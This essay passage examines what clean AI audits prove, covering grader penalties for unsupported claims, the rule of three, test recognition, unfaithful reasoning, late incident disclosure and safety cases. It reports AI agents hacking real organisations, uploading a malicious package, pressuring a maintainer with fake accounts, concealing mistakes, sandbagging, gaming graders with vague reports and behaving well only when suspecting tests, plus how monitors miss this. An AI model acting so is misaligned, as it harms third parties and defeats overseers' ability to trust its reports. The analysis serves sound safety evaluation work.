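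The grader could give undocumented claims a separate "unsettled" verdict worth 0 points, so that it doesn't punish those that are true. But a model can aim for this verdict. A coding agent that isn't sure its tests passed could report that "testing went well" and leave out the log. The claim is too vague to refute, and if the reward also favours reports that sound complete, the agent gains by making it.

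But the verdict doesn't have to be free. The grader can charge more for an unsettled claim if the agent could easily have supported it, for the same reason that silence counts more against a party that could easily have shown its evidence. Let a be the share of true claims of a given kind that an honest agent could support. A claim with probability p of being true then has probability pa of finding support, assuming that false claims never find any. If a supported claim earns 1 point and an unsupported one costs c, the average score is

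pa − (1 − pa)c

For the agent to gain only when p is greater than the target t, the price has to be

c = ta/(1 − ta)

With a target of 0.75, the prices could look like this:

| The agent's claim | Share of true claims it could support | Price without support |
|---|---|---|
| The change passed its tests | 0.95 | 2.48 |
| No other service calls the function | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| The algorithm is correct on every input | 0.05 | 0.04 |

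If an honest agent could support every true claim, the price would be 3, the same as Kalai and colleagues' penalty.

*TIAR* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model's own "I don't know". During training, abstaining earns 1 point if all the model's attempts at the question fail, 0 if half succeed, and −1 if all succeed. This scoring requires questions with known answers. An overseer that doesn't know the answers could estimate *a* the same way it tests how often agents can prove approvals it knows are real.

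It should base that estimate on what a careful agent could supply, not on what this agent usually supplies. Otherwise, an agent could reduce the penalty for its unsupported claims by not keeping test logs.

The penalty does little to discourage bluffing about claims that are almost impossible to support. If a false claim that the algorithm is correct on every input lost the agent 0.04 points but sounding confident earned it a bonus of 0.05, the agent would still gain by making the claim. The grader would have to remove such bonuses for unsupported claims, or reward a machine-checkable proof enough to make the agent try to produce one.

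## When does an audit that finds nothing show that a model is safe?

Suppose a company is deciding whether to let a coding agent it has trained change real code. It hires auditors, who watch the agent do a few hundred tasks and find nothing wrong. The head of engineering wants to start using the agent because the audit found no harmful trait, while the head of security wants to wait because the audit did not show that the agent is safe. Both describe the audit accurately, but they disagree about which predicate to close, meaning which property to assume is absent until someone shows it is present. The head of engineering makes this assumption about harmful traits, and the head of security makes it about safety.

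To judge whether an audit that finds nothing shows that a model is safe, we need to know how likely the audit was to expose a harmful trait if the model had one. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had trouble establishing this when it tested three Claude models for research sabotage in 2025. It found no sabotage and called the result encouraging, but warned that its tests might not catch a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success.

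### What 300 clean tests rule out

Statisticians use the rule of three for trials without failures. If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 300 trials, the limit is about 1%.

The rule comes from asking how often the agent could fail before a clean run would be surprising. If it fails a share r of the time, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

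(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − r) ≈ −3

For small r, ln(1 − r) is about −r, so r is about 3/n. An agent that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 tests in a row only about one time in 20.

A limit of 1% may not be very reassuring. If the agent makes 2,000 changes a month, the audit is consistent with almost 20 bad changes each month. The limit is also higher if the tests are less informative than they look.

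| The 300 clean tests | Failure rates they rule out |
|---|---|
| Independent, realistic, and the auditors notice every failure | Above 1% |
| The auditors notice only a quarter of failures | Above 4% |
| There are only 30 different tasks, and the agent always does the same thing on the same task | Above 10% |
| The agent recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those | Above 10% |
| The agent recognises every test and always behaves well in tests | None |

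In the last two rows, the agent behaves differently in tests than in use. More tests of the same kind would lower the limit in the fourth row but not help in the fifth.

### Situations that nobody tested

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble the agent's real work. In 2026 Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked a password or key, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

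Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted scope. When Anthropic later built such an exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in such tests about 30% of the time.

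An agent can therefore have a very low failure rate overall and a very high one in a rare situation. If such a situation came up in one task out of 1,000 and the agent did harm in 80% of those tasks, its overall failure rate would be 0.08%, far below the 1% limit. A random sample of 300 tasks would have only a 26% chance of including the situation. Over a million tasks, though, the agent would do harm about 800 times.

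Auditors can look for such situations deliberately instead of sampling ordinary tasks. UK AISI sees realistic methods of searching for failures as a key next step. But the rule of three doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use when tests are chosen this way, because they aren't a sample of that use.

Asking a model what it would do takes much less work than building realistic tests, but the answers can be misleading. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines an incident in UK AISI's tests in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The researchers took a summary of the model's work up to that point and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. They then either asked the model about the situation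 or let it continue in a simulation.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample after 16 additions. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. An auditor who had only interviewed the models would have missed these attacks.

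The researchers also added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. At that rate, an auditor who ran ten samples would see no attack about 28% of the time.

### When the model suspects a test

Claude Opus 5.5 produced no attacks for Järviniemi and colleagues to analyse. It may be safer than earlier models, but the researchers think part of the improvement may come from the model reasoning more often that it might be in an alignment test. Newer Claude models generally reasoned this way more often, and models that did so usually did not attack. The clean result alone doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain in real use.

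UK AISI gave a similar warning in April 2026 after auditing Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. Both refused to help with safety research much less often than earlier models, but the institute couldn't rule out that they had detected the test and behaved differently as a result.

Hiding a test from a capable model is difficult. In one experiment, UK AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite the staff's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and one of the human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

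But a model that thinks it is in a simulation doesn't always behave better. Mythos 5 kept stating that its surroundings were simulated while it attacked real systems. In Anthropic's simulated version of that incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment wasn't real. An artificial test can therefore make a model look better than it is if the model suspects that somebody is checking its conduct, or worse than it is if the model reasons that nobody can get hurt.

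Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model said it was in a simulation. This seems right, because a model that misbehaves whenever it thinks it is in a simulation may mistake a real situation for one, as Mythos 5 did, and misbehave there too. Good behaviour by a model that has recognised a test deserves less weight. The researchers in effect suspended judgement on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, leaving it out of this part of their study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

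### What a model leaves out of its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so auditors could search it for signs that a model suspects a test or knows it is doing harm. Finding none is reassuring only if the model would have written such thoughts down.

An audit that finds nothing often doesn't show that a model is safe, because the model may have suspected a test without writing so. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools for examining a model's internal activity showed Claude Mythos Preview doing this in about 29% of transcripts. An auditor who relied on the written reasoning would have missed the suspicion in all of them.

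In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models fail to mention, in their written reasoning, a hint they used. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one answer. When the hint made a model switch to the hinted answer, the model had evidently used it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. If an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model used a hint, and the model never claims to have used one it didn't, finding no mention lowers the probability only to 43% for Claude and 38% for DeepSeek.

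Those models are old now. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length describe their reasoning more accurately than other models do, though still not completely. But an auditor needs more than accuracy. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they left out key factors.

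More recently, Järviniemi and colleagues found that, among transcripts in which a model attacked, 11% to 57% contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, depending on the model. A monitor that looked only for such reasoning would have missed 43% to 89% of the attacks. Some of these models may never have considered the harm, so the missing reasoning doesn't necessarily mean they were concealing anything.

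A model's written reasoning can also mislead. Anthropic tested new monitors that read this reasoning after the fact. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. In July they reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed the targets were part of the simulation. They later wrote that they shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had said it believed. Monitors that can block an action in progress reliably caught this behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

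### Incidents that come to light late

A model's record in use is another source of evidence. Incident reports can take months to appear, so a company may be wrong to infer from a lack of reports that no incident has happened.

Anthropic disclosed three of its four incidents on 30 July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of exercises in which it thought Claude could have had internet access. The earliest of the three dated from April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The scan left out a set of transcripts from other exercises with internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident, a break-in from January that had gone unrecorded for about seven months. The July scan missed it because the list of relevant transcripts was incomplete, so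 reading the listed transcripts more carefully wouldn't have helped.

The victims could not be relied on to report the hacks either. Two of the three hacked companies hadn't noticed, according to the headline of *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026).

OpenAI was also slow to disclose incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company revealed six in September 2026, the earliest from October 2025. Its models had concealed mistakes, looked for leaked access keys and uploaded files to public websites without permission. OpenAI may have spent some of that time investigating incidents it already knew about. It now promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. These deadlines should shorten the wait after somebody flags an incident, but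 they don't help anyone notice one sooner.

An overseer can allow for the delay before incidents become public when it interprets a clean record. If incidents come to light at a steady rate, half of them within six months, an incident on the day of a model's release has an 11% chance of being public a month later. If the overseer initially put the probability of such an incident at 50%, a month without reports would lower it to 47%.

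After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is much better evidence than the July scan, partly because it covered far more transcripts and partly because the known incidents served as a test of the search. But four incidents make a small test, since a search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The staff who designed the search also knew what those four looked like, so the search might do worse on an unfamiliar kind of incident.

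Auditors can get more test cases from an auditing game, in which one team plants a fault in a model and another team tries to find it. In 2025, UK AISI reported an auditing game that evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. If auditors found the planted fault in 12 of 16 models, their estimated detection rate would be 75%, and a clean audit would lower the probability of a similar fault from 50% to 20%. The estimate holds only for auditors with the same access. A team that can search a model's training data may find faults that a team limited to chatting with the model would miss. A planted fault may also be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training.

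### Making the developer argue for safety

Whatever the auditors' detection rate, somebody has to decide whether the remaining doubt is acceptable. Requiring a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use, puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the developer can't make the argument, the system stays out of use, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses their use for frontier AI.

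The developer's main claim might be that the coding agent won't stop the company from paying its staff. Three narrower claims could support this: the agent has no access to the payroll system, it rarely makes harmful changes to the code that payroll relies on, and engineers can undo any such change before payday. A clean audit supports only the second. Engineers can check the first by trying to reach the payroll system from the agent's account, and the third by rehearsing a recovery. A reviewer can then challenge a particular claim instead of debating whether the agent is "safe".

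Some safety cases still depend heavily on the absence of evidence that a system is dangerous. In 2024 UK AISI published a template for arguing that a system cannot carry out cyberattacks. The evidence is mostly that the system fails at hacking tasks. But in 2026 the institute found that its measurements of agents' abilities changed when it raised the limit on the computing power they could use. An agent that failed every task under a low limit might succeed at some under a higher one, so the argument holds only up to the limit the testers used.

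AI developers have begun to accept this burden. The forum post *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes a commitment to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the developer has reduced them to acceptable levels. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards that such documentation could cover, including isolated research environments, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release.

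A developer that writes its own safety case has an interest in the conclusion, and it chooses which tests to run and which results to include. A reviewer should therefore also ask which tests are missing. Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts from outside the period of its incidents, so METR can look for problems that Anthropic didn't select.

### Can anyone prove that a model is safe?

Critics would be right to object that nobody will ever prove a model safe, if "safe" means that no input could ever lead it to do harm. Tests can't establish the coding agent's claim (c), that its algorithm is correct on every input, for the same reason. A company that demanded such proof would never use any model, and the demand wouldn't help it tell careful developers from careless ones.

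Safety cases have a less demanding aim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls for developers to explain why a system is "safe enough", which it defines as not posing unacceptable risk. The amount of evidence needed depends on how much a failure would cost. Suppose the company will accept an average loss of £1 per change.

| Where the agent works | Cost of a failure | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean tests needed |
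|---|---|---|---|
| Help pages | £50 | 1 in 50 | 150 |
| Login system | £5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Payroll | £100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

The developer could easily run 150 tests, and perhaps 15,000. It would struggle to build 300,000 realistic and independent ones, and even more to keep the agent from recognising them as tests. For payroll, it would do better to reduce the cost of a failure, for example by having the agent work on a copy that engineers compare with the original before anyone gets paid. 150 clean tests would again be enough if that brought the cost down to £50.

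This reply to the critics works less well for the most dangerous systems. If a failure could kill many people, no practical number of tests would be enough, and the developer might have no reliable way to limit the damage. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. A developer that can't meet the standard would have to hold the system back, and the public would lose any benefits it might have brought. Holding it back may be right when the possible harm is large enough, even though failing to meet the standard doesn't show that the system is dangerous.

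If the standard varies with the stakes, someone also has to assess the stakes correctly. Anthropic's four incidents all happened in exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. If they had been, a model that attacked everything it could reach would have harmed nobody, and almost any failure rate would have been acceptable. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. Checking the isolation was therefore more important than checking the model, and an engineer could have done it by trying to open a web page.
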